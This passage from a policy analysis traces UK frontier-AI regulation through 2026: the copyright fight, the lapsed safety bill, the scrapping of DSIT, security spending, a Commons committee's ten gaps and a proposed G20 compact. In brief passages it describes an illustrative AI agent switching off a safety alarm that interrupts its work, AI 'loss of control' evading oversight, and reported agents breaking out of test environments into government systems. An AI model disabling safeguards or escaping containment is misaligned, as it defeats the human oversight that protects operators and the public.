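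Their victory had less practical effect because little large-scale training takes place in Britain. An illustrator whose pictures a company copied in the US still has to rely on American law, and she may not find out about the copying. In a survey by an artists' collecting society, 22% said they knew that a developer had used their work, and 63% were unsure. Most publicly known licensing deals are between large copyright owners and large developers.

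The biggest AI companies lost little, since they can train abroad and sell in Britain. Small British developers were probably hurt most, because they must buy licences or take a legal risk, and they have less money for lawyers or an overseas operation. Ministers thought the rule was holding back Britain's AI industry, but it mostly affected the home-grown companies they wanted to help.

The copyright dispute is the best evidence so far of how the wish to be a hub affects British rules. Ministers of both parties wanted to relax copyright law to attract AI companies, but retreated when a large, well-organised British industry with famous supporters and many allies in the Lords opposed them. Governments therefore do not always put AI investment first. No comparable industry would gain from a law on testing frontier models. AI assurance firms might, but they are far smaller and depend on the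 developers' goodwill.

Option 1 would have made compliance with British copyright law a condition of selling a model in Britain, wherever the developer had trained it. The government warned that some foreign developers might then delay their best models or leave the British market. Ministers could make the same objection to compulsory safety testing. But officials said the risk depended on how the cost of licences compared with the value of British sales, and licences for billions of works would cost far more than a few weeks of tests. Many developers already let AISI test their models without payment.

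### How the safety law lapsed

In June 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, delayed Labour's promised AI law so that it could also cover copyright. After the March 2026 report, ministers had no copyright policy to add. They could have gone back to the narrow bill they had planned in 2024, but they moved away from the idea of a bill.

On 28 April Narayan told an MP in a written answer recorded in Hansard that regulators should deal with nearly all AI "at the point of use". This was the approach the Conservatives had taken in 2023, and it left out the separate rules for frontier developers that Labour's manifesto had promised. Narayan said AISI's role was to gather evidence about the risks.

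Kyle had expected the broader bill to wait for the 2026 King's Speech, but the government did not introduce a bill on frontier models in the new session. On 20 May an MP asked Narayan what he would do to move beyond voluntary agreements, given warnings that advanced AI could be as dangerous as nuclear or biological weapons. Narayan replied that many rules already applied to the use of AI, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers power to bring unregulated chatbots under the rules on illegal content, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026).

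Ministers attached the chatbot power to a much larger law on crime, which gives some support to the claim that they can act quickly. They were acting on illegal content, a familiar harm with identifiable victims, for which Britain already had a regulator and a set of rules. The risk that a model might help someone build a weapon is unfamiliar and has no identifiable victims, and Britain had no regulator or rules for it.

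By June, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had made the question more urgent. An MP asked for a law that would let AISI delay or prevent the launch of a dangerous model in Britain. According to Hansard, the minister answered that AISI had tested both models before their launch and that the National Cyber Security Centre had helped advise companies and regulators on precautions. This was a good account of what voluntary testing could do, but it did not address the MP's case, in which the tests go badly and the developer wants to launch anyway.

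Ministers never announced that they had abandoned the law. Over successive answers, they stopped promising to legislate and began defending the existing system. American pressure and concern about investment may both have contributed. A simpler reason was that AISI was getting the models it asked for. With working tests and no public crisis, ministers could easily put off a difficult bill for another year. That reason no longer held in September, when AISI lost early access for several weeks.

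### Burnham abolishes the technology department

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 and scrapped DSIT, then a little over three years old, the same day, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* (2026). His government argued that technology was part of every industry and public service rather than a separate sector. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, it divided DSIT's work as follows.

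| Work | New home |
|---|---|
| Overall direction of AI policy | An AI Taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, with a prime ministerial adviser on AI |
| AI strategy, AI in the public sector, and AISI | The Cabinet Office, which coordinates government |
| Science, innovation and support for new companies | The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service | The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |

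Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* (2026) reported that Narayan had become Minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, with a right to attend cabinet. He had been a junior minister at DSIT, so AI now had more senior representation in government, although it no longer had its own department.

Two technology industry groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition, had published an open letter against the change on the Saturday before Burnham took office, according to The Stack's *UK tech industry pleads don't do it to rumours of DSIT's demise* (2026). The Institute for Government, a think tank, also thought the decision was a mistake. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, argued that the department had only just recovered from the disruption of its creation. Reorganisations can cost hundreds of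 millions of pounds once lost working time is included. Dunlop added that the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office, so being at the centre of government does not guarantee influence.

Some of the predicted confusion followed. Two weeks after the announcement, the Commons science committee complained that it was still unclear where many of DSIT's civil servants would work, according to Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*.

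The move had advantages for AISI. The Cabinet Office works closely with the prime minister and handles national security, which suits an institute that tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons. AISI also left a department that had spent much of its time courting AI companies. But it did not become independent. The Cabinet Office was now also responsible for AI strategy, and the new taskforce was to pursue AI's opportunities for growth. Narayan answered for AISI in one department while working in another that promoted business. Kyle had planned to reduce this conflict of interest by putting AISI at arm's length from ministers, but it remained after the move.

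### A warier tone and a proposed ban

The new government wanted to sound less enthusiastic about technology companies than Starmer's. Ali recounts in *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham's biggest priorities* that Narayan told the Financial Times the government rejected "tech boosterism" and would use regulation and other measures against the "material risks" of AI to jobs and national security. Burnham's team was reportedly also sceptical about courting American technology companies. Narayan's language had changed since the spring, when he defended the existing rules, but he did not announce a bill.

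Some MPs wanted to go much further. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that would far exceed human abilities and that people might be unable to control. The bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating it in the UK. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government help because they get very little time for debate.

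In a letter three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The signatories included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, and members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, published the letter. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

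The refusal is defensible. A ban needs a test for when a model has become superintelligent, and a developer may not be able to tell until after training. British law also could not stop a laboratory in California from building such a system. Supporters of a ban could answer that an Act would give Britain a clear position in negotiations with other countries, and that it would disrupt little, because the government knows of no frontier training in British data centres. Since a ban would not have closed an existing business, concern about investment can only partly explain the refusal, though ministers may have feared how companies would interpret a ban.

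Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. At the Labour Party conference later that month, Narayan said people should take such worries seriously when they come from inside the laboratories. *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "testing is good but clearly insufficient". In March the minister had held that AISI needed no more powers. He was now calling for stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, rather than legal duties on developers. He also thought that several large logical steps separated the present risks from human extinction.

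### Public opinion

Ministers were more cautious about regulation than the public. In a January 2025 YouGov poll that the campaign group ControlAI paid for, 87% of British adults supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and 60% supported a ban on AI that is smarter than humans. The second figure in particular may overstate support, because ControlAI chose the questions and respondents did not have to weigh a ban against the benefits of AI.

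The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which do not campaign for a ban, found a similar though milder preference in a survey they published in March 2025. In it, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier. These results suggest a testing law would have been popular, but they do not show that many voters would have punished ministers for failing to pass one, which may be why the promise was so easy to drop.

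### Does copyright law already ban frontier AI?

At the same party conference, Narayan argued against legislating on the grounds that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model there. Breese reports that Narayan therefore saw no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

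Lawyers disputed this account. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A company may train a model in Britain on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue for infringement, but the company is unlikely to have committed a crime. Buyers thought Narayan was really describing how difficult and expensive it is to get the rights to enough material. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing, another law firm, said the Getty case was the closest British courts had come to the question, but Getty had dropped its claim about training.

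Narayan was nearly right about what companies do. Training a competitive general-purpose model takes billions of works, Britain has no broad exception for copying them, and the government knows of nobody training frontier models in the country. But the government's March assessment called copyright law a "significant constraint" on such training, not a prohibition.

Copyright law has obvious gaps as a protection against dangerous AI models. A rich developer could buy licences, or use posts from a social network whose users have agreed to it. It could also train a model abroad and run it in a British data centre. Developers improve their models partly by rewarding them for solving mathematical and programming problems, which may require little protected material. A court would consider whether the developer had copied a work without permission, not whether the model was safe.

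The government had been trying to remove both of the barriers that Narayan described. It was helping companies build data centres and get power for them, and until March it had also wanted to relax copyright law. If ministers had succeeded, Britain would have lost what Narayan now presented as its protection against superintelligence.

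## October to December 2026: security spending, MPs' call for a law and the G20 plan

In late September 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, saw no point in an AI bill for its own sake. On 12 October he promised at Imperial College London that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". The two statements are compatible because he did not say which laws were necessary. Ministers were under growing pressure to explain their plans. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had written in mid-September to ask about their approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

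### Narayan's speech and the cyber bill

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. He said Parliament's laws to protect children in mills achieved little until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and praised AISI's experts. The comparison also counts against his policy, because the inspectors of 1833 could enter a mill and enforce the law there, whereas AISI needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

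Narayan also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he did not propose to make this compulsory. Companies had promised much the same in Seoul in 2024, and several had since weakened that promise.

The nearest thing to a legal measure was a statement in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release from the same day, that ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the wider rules around it, to deal with some AI risks. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the bill toughens cybersecurity rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. These organisations would have to report serious attacks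 within 24 hours, and those that cut corners would face larger fines.

Ministers were considering two additions: one to help the government find out about serious AI incidents and near misses, and another to protect essential services from "loss of control", where an AI system acting by itself evades human oversight. Separately, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

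Suppose a water company lets an AI agent adjust its pumps, and the agent switches off an alarm that keeps interrupting its work. An engineer notices before anyone is harmed. If the company had to report this near miss, officials could warn every other company using the same agent. Such a rule would be useful, and aviation has relied on similar reporting for decades. But the duty would fall on the water company. The Cabinet Office said it would settle the details with "the operators who would need to deliver them", which suggests ministers were thinking of the users of AI. A developer in California whose model did the same thing in a laboratory would have no duty to tell anyone in Britain.

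The proposal therefore extends Britain's approach since 2023 of regulating AI where people use it. It is still a change, because a general cyber law would for the first time mention loss of control, a risk that ministers had left to AISI's researchers and international declarations.

### The Chancellor's package

Twelve days later the Chancellor, John Healey, announced the AI spending in his forthcoming Budget. The table gives the main sums from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

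| Item | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | £100m for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, and £65m for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| AISI | £120m | Testing, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
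| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Defending computer systems with AI agents, including £25m for British AI and cybersecurity companies |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | Investing in British AI companies |
| Research on jobs | £10m a year | Finding out how AI will change work |

Healey also promised money for chip design in Edinburgh and an AI centre in Manchester. The first four items in the table are for security and total £415 million. Biosecurity accounts for 40% of that, the two cyber projects 31% and AISI 29%.

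The security money is about seven times what Healey added to the Sovereign AI Fund, although ministers had put sovereign AI first in March. Over the whole year, the government still planned to spend far more on building AI than on testing it or defending against it, because its earlier commitments to sovereign AI were much larger. They included £2 billion for public computing and the fund's original £500 million.

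AISI's parent department had planned to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30, a cut from the year before. If ministers spread the extra £120 million evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI would have £100 million a year, two-thirds more than planned. It could then hire more testers or pay them better, but it would have no new right to access models.

HM Treasury presented security spending partly as a way to attract business, saying the package would give "investors and innovators confidence to build here" and encourage companies and public services to adopt AI. Some of the money, such as the £25 million for cybersecurity companies, is itself industrial support. Officials were also planning a regulatory sandbox for AI agents that defend infrastructure.

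In late November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, used a larger figure. He said the Budget had put another £500 million behind testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. This was on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The £500 million does not match Healey's list, and there are two ways to reconcile them:

- If Burnham was counting biosecurity, £415 million of his total comes from the October list and the other £85 million is extra, presumably for schools, hospitals and councils.
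- If he was not, only AISI and the two cyber projects count. They come to £250 million, and the extra money is another £250 million.

Burnham's description does not mention biology, which favours the second reading. Either way, adding £415 million and £500 million together would count some money twice, because at least half of the £500 million is already in the October list.

### Credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

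The new AI Biosecurity Lab will also receive up to £200 million in "model credits" from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab can use the credits only to run the two companies' models. HM Treasury called the credits a vote of confidence in Britain's AI talent and its work on biological threats.

The credits have a face value of up to £200 million, twice the £100 million in cash that the government is giving the lab. They probably cost the two companies much less than their face value, because a developer's prices normally cover more than the electricity and chips needed to answer a question. The companies may also provide less than the full amount, since the offer is for "up to" £200 million. The lab also needs scientists, equipment and secure buildings, which it cannot buy with credits.

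This is still a good offer for the lab's researchers. Searching genetic data for signs of a new pathogen may take a lot of computing, and they will be able to use some of the best models. HM Treasury also announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology, so the lab does not have to rely on just two suppliers.

This arrangement is awkward because the same government tests these companies' models for whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. AISI and the new lab are separate bodies, and nobody has shown that the credits came with conditions. But if ministers wanted to impose a costly rule on OpenAI or Anthropic, they would now have to consider the effect on a national laboratory that relies partly on the two companies' donated credits. There is also reason for caution because the White House asked both companies in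 September to keep new models from AISI, and it could interrupt the supply to the lab in the same way.

### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's committee began its inquiry on 13 October. It first heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain the safety concerns that had led them to leave. MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI and senior officials appeared last.

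The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published five weeks later, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety and calls for new laws to address them. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Its support for regulation is somewhat surprising because its job is to scrutinise the department that promotes British business. The MPs praised AISI as a world leader, but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that a company will act when AISI thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does.

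The table's right-hand column gives an example of a rule that would help to close each gap. These examples are not the committee's recommendations.

| Gap | Position in late 2026 | Example of a legal remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Each developer sets its own danger thresholds | Ministers set thresholds and Parliament approves them |
| 2. Power to obtain access to models | AISI tests what developers agree to share | A developer must submit a model before selling it in Britain |
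| 3. Independent verification of safety claims | Developers decide whether outsiders check their claims | An approved auditor checks each safety report |
| 4. Controls on internal use, training and containment | Developers set their own controls | A company must tell a regulator when it starts to use a very capable model internally |
| 5. Evidence of safety before release | A developer can launch without proving anything to the government | The developer must explain in writing why the model is safe enough |
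| 6. Compulsory incident reporting | Ministers are considering it for essential services | Developers must report serious incidents within days |
| 7. Power to restrict or stop a model | AISI cannot delay a release | A regulator can suspend sales in Britain |
| 8. Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model | Stricter tests apply before a developer publishes the weights |
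| 9. Liability and redress | Victims may struggle to show which company was at fault | The developer shares liability for harm it could have foreseen |
| 10. Protection for whistleblowers | General employment law covers some disclosures | Staff can take warnings about AI to a named regulator |

Several of these measures depend on one another. A regulator can't sensibly use a power to stop a model unless the law defines how much risk is too much and somebody has been able to test the model. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection could work by themselves, and would give the government information that pre-release tests may miss.

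British law could also do more about some of the gaps than others. Conditions on sales in Britain would help with access, evidence of safety and the power to stop, but not with what a company does inside an American office. Open-weight models would be even harder to regulate. The committee was worried about the growing number from Chinese developers because such models are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. A Chinese company that posts a model online may never sell anything in Britain, so a British rule would mostly affect the British companies that host or use it.

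The committee accepted that no single measure would be enough and suggested five that might have to work together: laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the most interesting for frontier AI. Since 1974, British health and safety law has similarly required employers to keep workers safe so far as is reasonably practicable, while leaving much of the detail to regulations and guidance that officials can update. Such a duty would suit a technology that changes every few months better than a fixed list of tests would, but developers would not know exactly what they had to do until a regulator or a court had decided some cases.

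### Who would enforce it?

The committee stressed that AISI is not a regulator. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, had already called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. This would deal with the old problem of a biased hiring tool built on an American model, because one body could trace the fault from the recruiter back to the developer.

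A separate regulator would let AISI remain a research body, which should make it easier to keep its staff and the developers' cooperation. AISI's researchers would also be under less pressure to soften a finding because of its legal consequences.

Officials, however, feared that AISI might lose its early access to American models even if the regulator were a separate body, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. The fear is plausible. A developer that shows AISI a weakness today expects help fixing it, but if AISI could pass the finding to a regulator, the developer might be fined. Parliament could restrict what AISI passes on, but the regulator would then know less about the models it was supposed to judge. A reasonable compromise would be to let AISI keep ordinary findings confidential and require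 it to report only those that cross a threshold set in law. Setting the threshold would again require the definitions that the committee found missing.

### Would safeguards help growth?

*Guardrails for growth* argues that Britain will gain economically from AI only if businesses and public services trust it enough to use it widely, and that they will not trust it unless the government can manage the risks. The committee's MPs also thought Britain could export AI assurance.

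To show what is at stake, the committee used estimates from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. AI could raise the growth of British labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year over the next decade. The committee converted the top of this range into up to £38 billion of extra output a year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The arithmetic is right. The £38 billion is 1.3% of an economy of about £2.9 trillion, roughly Britain's current size. An extra 1.3% a year for ten years makes an economy 13.8% larger than it would otherwise have been, because each year's gain builds on the last:

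£2.92 trillion × (1.013¹⁰ − 1) ≈ £403 billion

The same calculation using the bottom of the OECD's range gives about £12 billion in the first year and £119 billion after ten. The committee gave only the higher figures, preceded by "up to", although the top of the range is more than three times the bottom. The calculation also assumes that people work as many hours as before. If AI puts many of them out of work, output will rise by less than productivity does.

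The committee's £400 billion figure matches the estimate that Narayan traced to a Google report, but only by coincidence. It has a better source and refers to the mid-2030s rather than 2030, but readers could easily take it as confirmation of the discredited estimate.

A larger problem is that the OECD was estimating the effect of AI, not of trust or regulation, so we cannot tell from its figures how much of the gain Britain would lose without a safety law. The share of British businesses using AI doubled in the year to early 2026, while the government was letting its promised law lapse, so a lack of regulation was not stopping companies from adopting AI. The committee's argument is more convincing about the future. MPs referred to recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems. One serious accident in a hospital or a power station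 might make people reject AI for years. A safety law is partly insurance against that, and can be worth having even if it never raises growth in an ordinary year.

### AISI's letter and Burnham's evidence

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks from AI. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) was published the next day at his request. Governments seldom publish their security advisers' advice so quickly. Publishing it let MPs judge the warning for themselves and made it harder for Burnham's ministers to ignore.

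He gave evidence the same afternoon to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons select committees and questions the prime minister a few times a year. His main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. From what AISI and the heads of AI laboratories had told him, he believed the world might be approaching this point, beyond which AI could change in ways that nobody fully understands or can be sure of controlling. Two days earlier he had asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind how worried they were, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

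In 2023 Rishi Sunak had also taken up AI safety soon after meeting the heads of these three companies. They know more than anyone else about their unreleased models, so a prime minister should talk to them. Burnham could compare what they said with advice from AISI, the government team that tests their products, which Sunak could not do before AISI existed. Being able to make that comparison is probably the best return so far on the money spent on AISI.

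Attackers had recently broken into systems at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The Prime Minister's Office said investigations were continuing, but that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would impose firm duties on water companies, but it did not cover government services. The government promised to amend the bill, but only to commit ministers to reviewing whether its rules should cover them.

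Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. A Cabinet committee is a group of senior ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, so this one could settle some of the disputes left when he abolished the technology department in July and split its work. The committee is meant both to "unlock the opportunities" of AI and to manage it safely. It will not remove the tension between these aims, but the prime minister will have to decide when a safety measure threatens an investment.

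### The Manchester Compact

Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The main proposal from Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, was for its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, built on four guardrails.

| Guardrail | What Britain can already offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | AISI's research on loss of control | An agreed way to prove that a model is controllable |
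| Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly | Companies' voluntary promises | A British law that requires developers to report |
| Independent experts can check that developers manage the risks | AISI's tests and a growing assurance industry | A right to examine models |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors | Laws against some misuse, and the new biosecurity lab | Control over open-weight models after release |

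The first guardrail is the hardest scientifically, and the fourth is mostly an aim. The second and third overlap with several of the committee's ten gaps, including incident reporting and independent verification. Burnham was therefore asking other governments to agree to measures that his own had not yet required.

He asked AISI to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries. The October announcement had also promised support for AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system. Verification is important to agreements between rivals. If the US and China both promised to keep humans in control of AI research, each would want some proof that the other was complying, but neither would want to hand over its own models. Several British organisations work on this problem,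 so Britain could be useful here even though it has no frontier developer of its own.

The plan moves AI safety talks outside the summit series that Britain started at Bletchley Park. Each summit's host chose the subject and the guests, and by the New Delhi summit safety was no longer the main subject. The G20 presidency lets Britain set the agenda again. The G20's membership is fixed, so Britain cannot leave China out of the main discussion, as it left China out of the testing session in 2023. The members include the US, China, India and the EU, and so nearly all the governments with direct power over a frontier developer.

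However, the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. A government can also stay away, as the US did from the Johannesburg summit in 2025. The US and China both endorsed the AI declarations at Bletchley and New Delhi, but only the US signed in Seoul and only China signed in Paris. Both countries acknowledged catastrophic risks at Bletchley, so a common statement about danger is possible, but a common promise to let outsiders check models would be new.

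The Straits Times interpreted the White House's October decision to let AISI test models again as a softer stance on international safety work. But American officials had stopped an ally's tests only weeks earlier, and they may be much less willing to accept checks by a group that includes China.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also supports an international agreement, and asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention in 2027. MPs saw an agreement as an addition to domestic law, while the government increasingly described it as the better alternative.

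### Reynolds's case against acting alone

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made the government's fullest argument against a testing law in a BBC interview on 6 December. He said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that no country could pass such a law alone. Constantin reports that he feared Britain might take a legal step and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He saw the race to build AI largely as a contest between the US and China, and thought having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

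He said that it was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He also argued that Britain needs advanced models to defend itself against the dangers they create (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

The timing was uncomfortable because a day earlier Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had told a conference in Doha that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before release, which she compared with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. She also contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, a ratio of 1 to 25,000. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of the larger sum is presumably spent on chips and data centres, but it shows how small the public effort is. Metreweli wanted testing to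 become an established requirement but did not say that Britain should legislate alone, so she and Reynolds may disagree less than the headlines suggested.

Most of the committee's proposals do not depend on slowing down a laboratory in California or Shenzhen, which Reynolds is right that a British law could not do. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, which is how the country regulates imported cars and medicines. Parliament also has companies to regulate, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI have researchers in London and all the big developers have British customers.

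His warning covers two kinds of access. The first is AISI's access to models before release, which it lost for several weeks in September even though Britain had no testing law and the government was promising not to hurry into one. The second is the access of ordinary customers, including hospitals and banks, to models on general sale. Companies have a strong reason to keep selling to these customers, and a test lasting a few weeks costs little compared with the revenue from a large, rich country.

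Ministers had evidence that foreign companies will accept British rules. In his October speech, Narayan was proud of having stood up to "the richest man in the world", apparently Elon Musk, and of having Britain's position "upheld in practice". He gave this as one of several examples of the government acting against new online harms. Musk's companies did not leave Britain. But the dispute was about a product's effect on British users, and a government may find it harder to win an argument about an unreleased model.

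The most serious risk to access comes from Washington rather than the companies. If Britain required American developers to submit new models for testing, the White House could forbid them to comply, perhaps with export controls like those it used against Anthropic in June. The developers would then have to stop selling those models in Britain, even if they wanted to stay, and British cyber defenders might have weaker tools than their attackers. The loss would matter because government pilots with frontier AI had already found and helped to fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities.

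Parliament could reduce this danger by writing exceptions into the law. The law could let public cyber defenders use a model before the tests were finished, and let ministers suspend the duty when a developer's own government prevents it from complying. It could also accept results from the American testing body, as medicines regulators sometimes rely on each other's inspections. Each exception would make the law more acceptable to Washington but less effective.

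### California, New York and the EU

Other places have legislated without losing frontier models, though none of them is a perfect comparison with Britain.

| Place | Main duties on frontier developers | Bargaining position |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Very strong, because most leading American developers are based there |
| New York | From January 2027, publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Strong, because it would be hard to sell across the US but not in New York |
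| EU | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents | Strong, because of a market of about 450 million people |
| Britain | None specific to frontier models | Weaker, with about 69 million people and no control over the developers' headquarters |

California's law has applied since January 2026, and the developers have stayed. This is weak evidence of how they would respond to a British law, because moving a headquarters is far more disruptive than delaying a foreign launch. The EU is a better comparison because, like Britain, it gets most of its frontier models from foreign developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google continued to sell their models there after the EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

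But European customers have sometimes had to wait. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after Britain, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. A year later Meta said it would not release a model that handled images as well as text in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Both examples partly support Reynolds, since they suggest that a company may delay or withhold a particular product, especially when it cannot tell what the rules require. But they do not show that a country with an AI law loses frontier models altogether, and both arose mainly from data protection rather than safety testing.

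None of these laws requires a government test before a developer releases a model. The EU comes closest, because the European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, but developers do not need its approval for each launch. If Britain made such a test compulsory, it would go further than any of them, with less bargaining power. Reynolds's caution on that point is reasonable, and the foreign examples do not prove him wrong.

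They do weaken the same argument against a more modest law. A developer that already publishes a safety framework in California could send the same document to a British regulator, and one that reports a serious incident to New York within 72 hours could send that report too. Whistleblower protection for staff in Britain would not require a company to hand over anything. These measures would at least partly fill several of the gaps the committee identified. It is hard to believe that a developer would abandon British customers to avoid them, or that the White House would object to duties that American states already impose.

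A modest law might also help the Manchester Compact by giving Britain a working example to show other governments when it asks them to be open about risks and report incidents quickly. The US and China have little to gain from a British promise to regulate companies that are mostly American, so ministers would have a weak case for holding such measures back to trade in the negotiations. The case would be stronger if Britain had a frontier industry whose restraint other countries wanted.

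According to Business Quarter, Burnham had kept the option of introducing protections before international talks finished. Narayan's promise to legislate where necessary also still stood. By convention, ministers reply to a select committee within two months, so Byrne could expect a reply on his ten gaps by mid-January 2027, in the first weeks of the G20 presidency.
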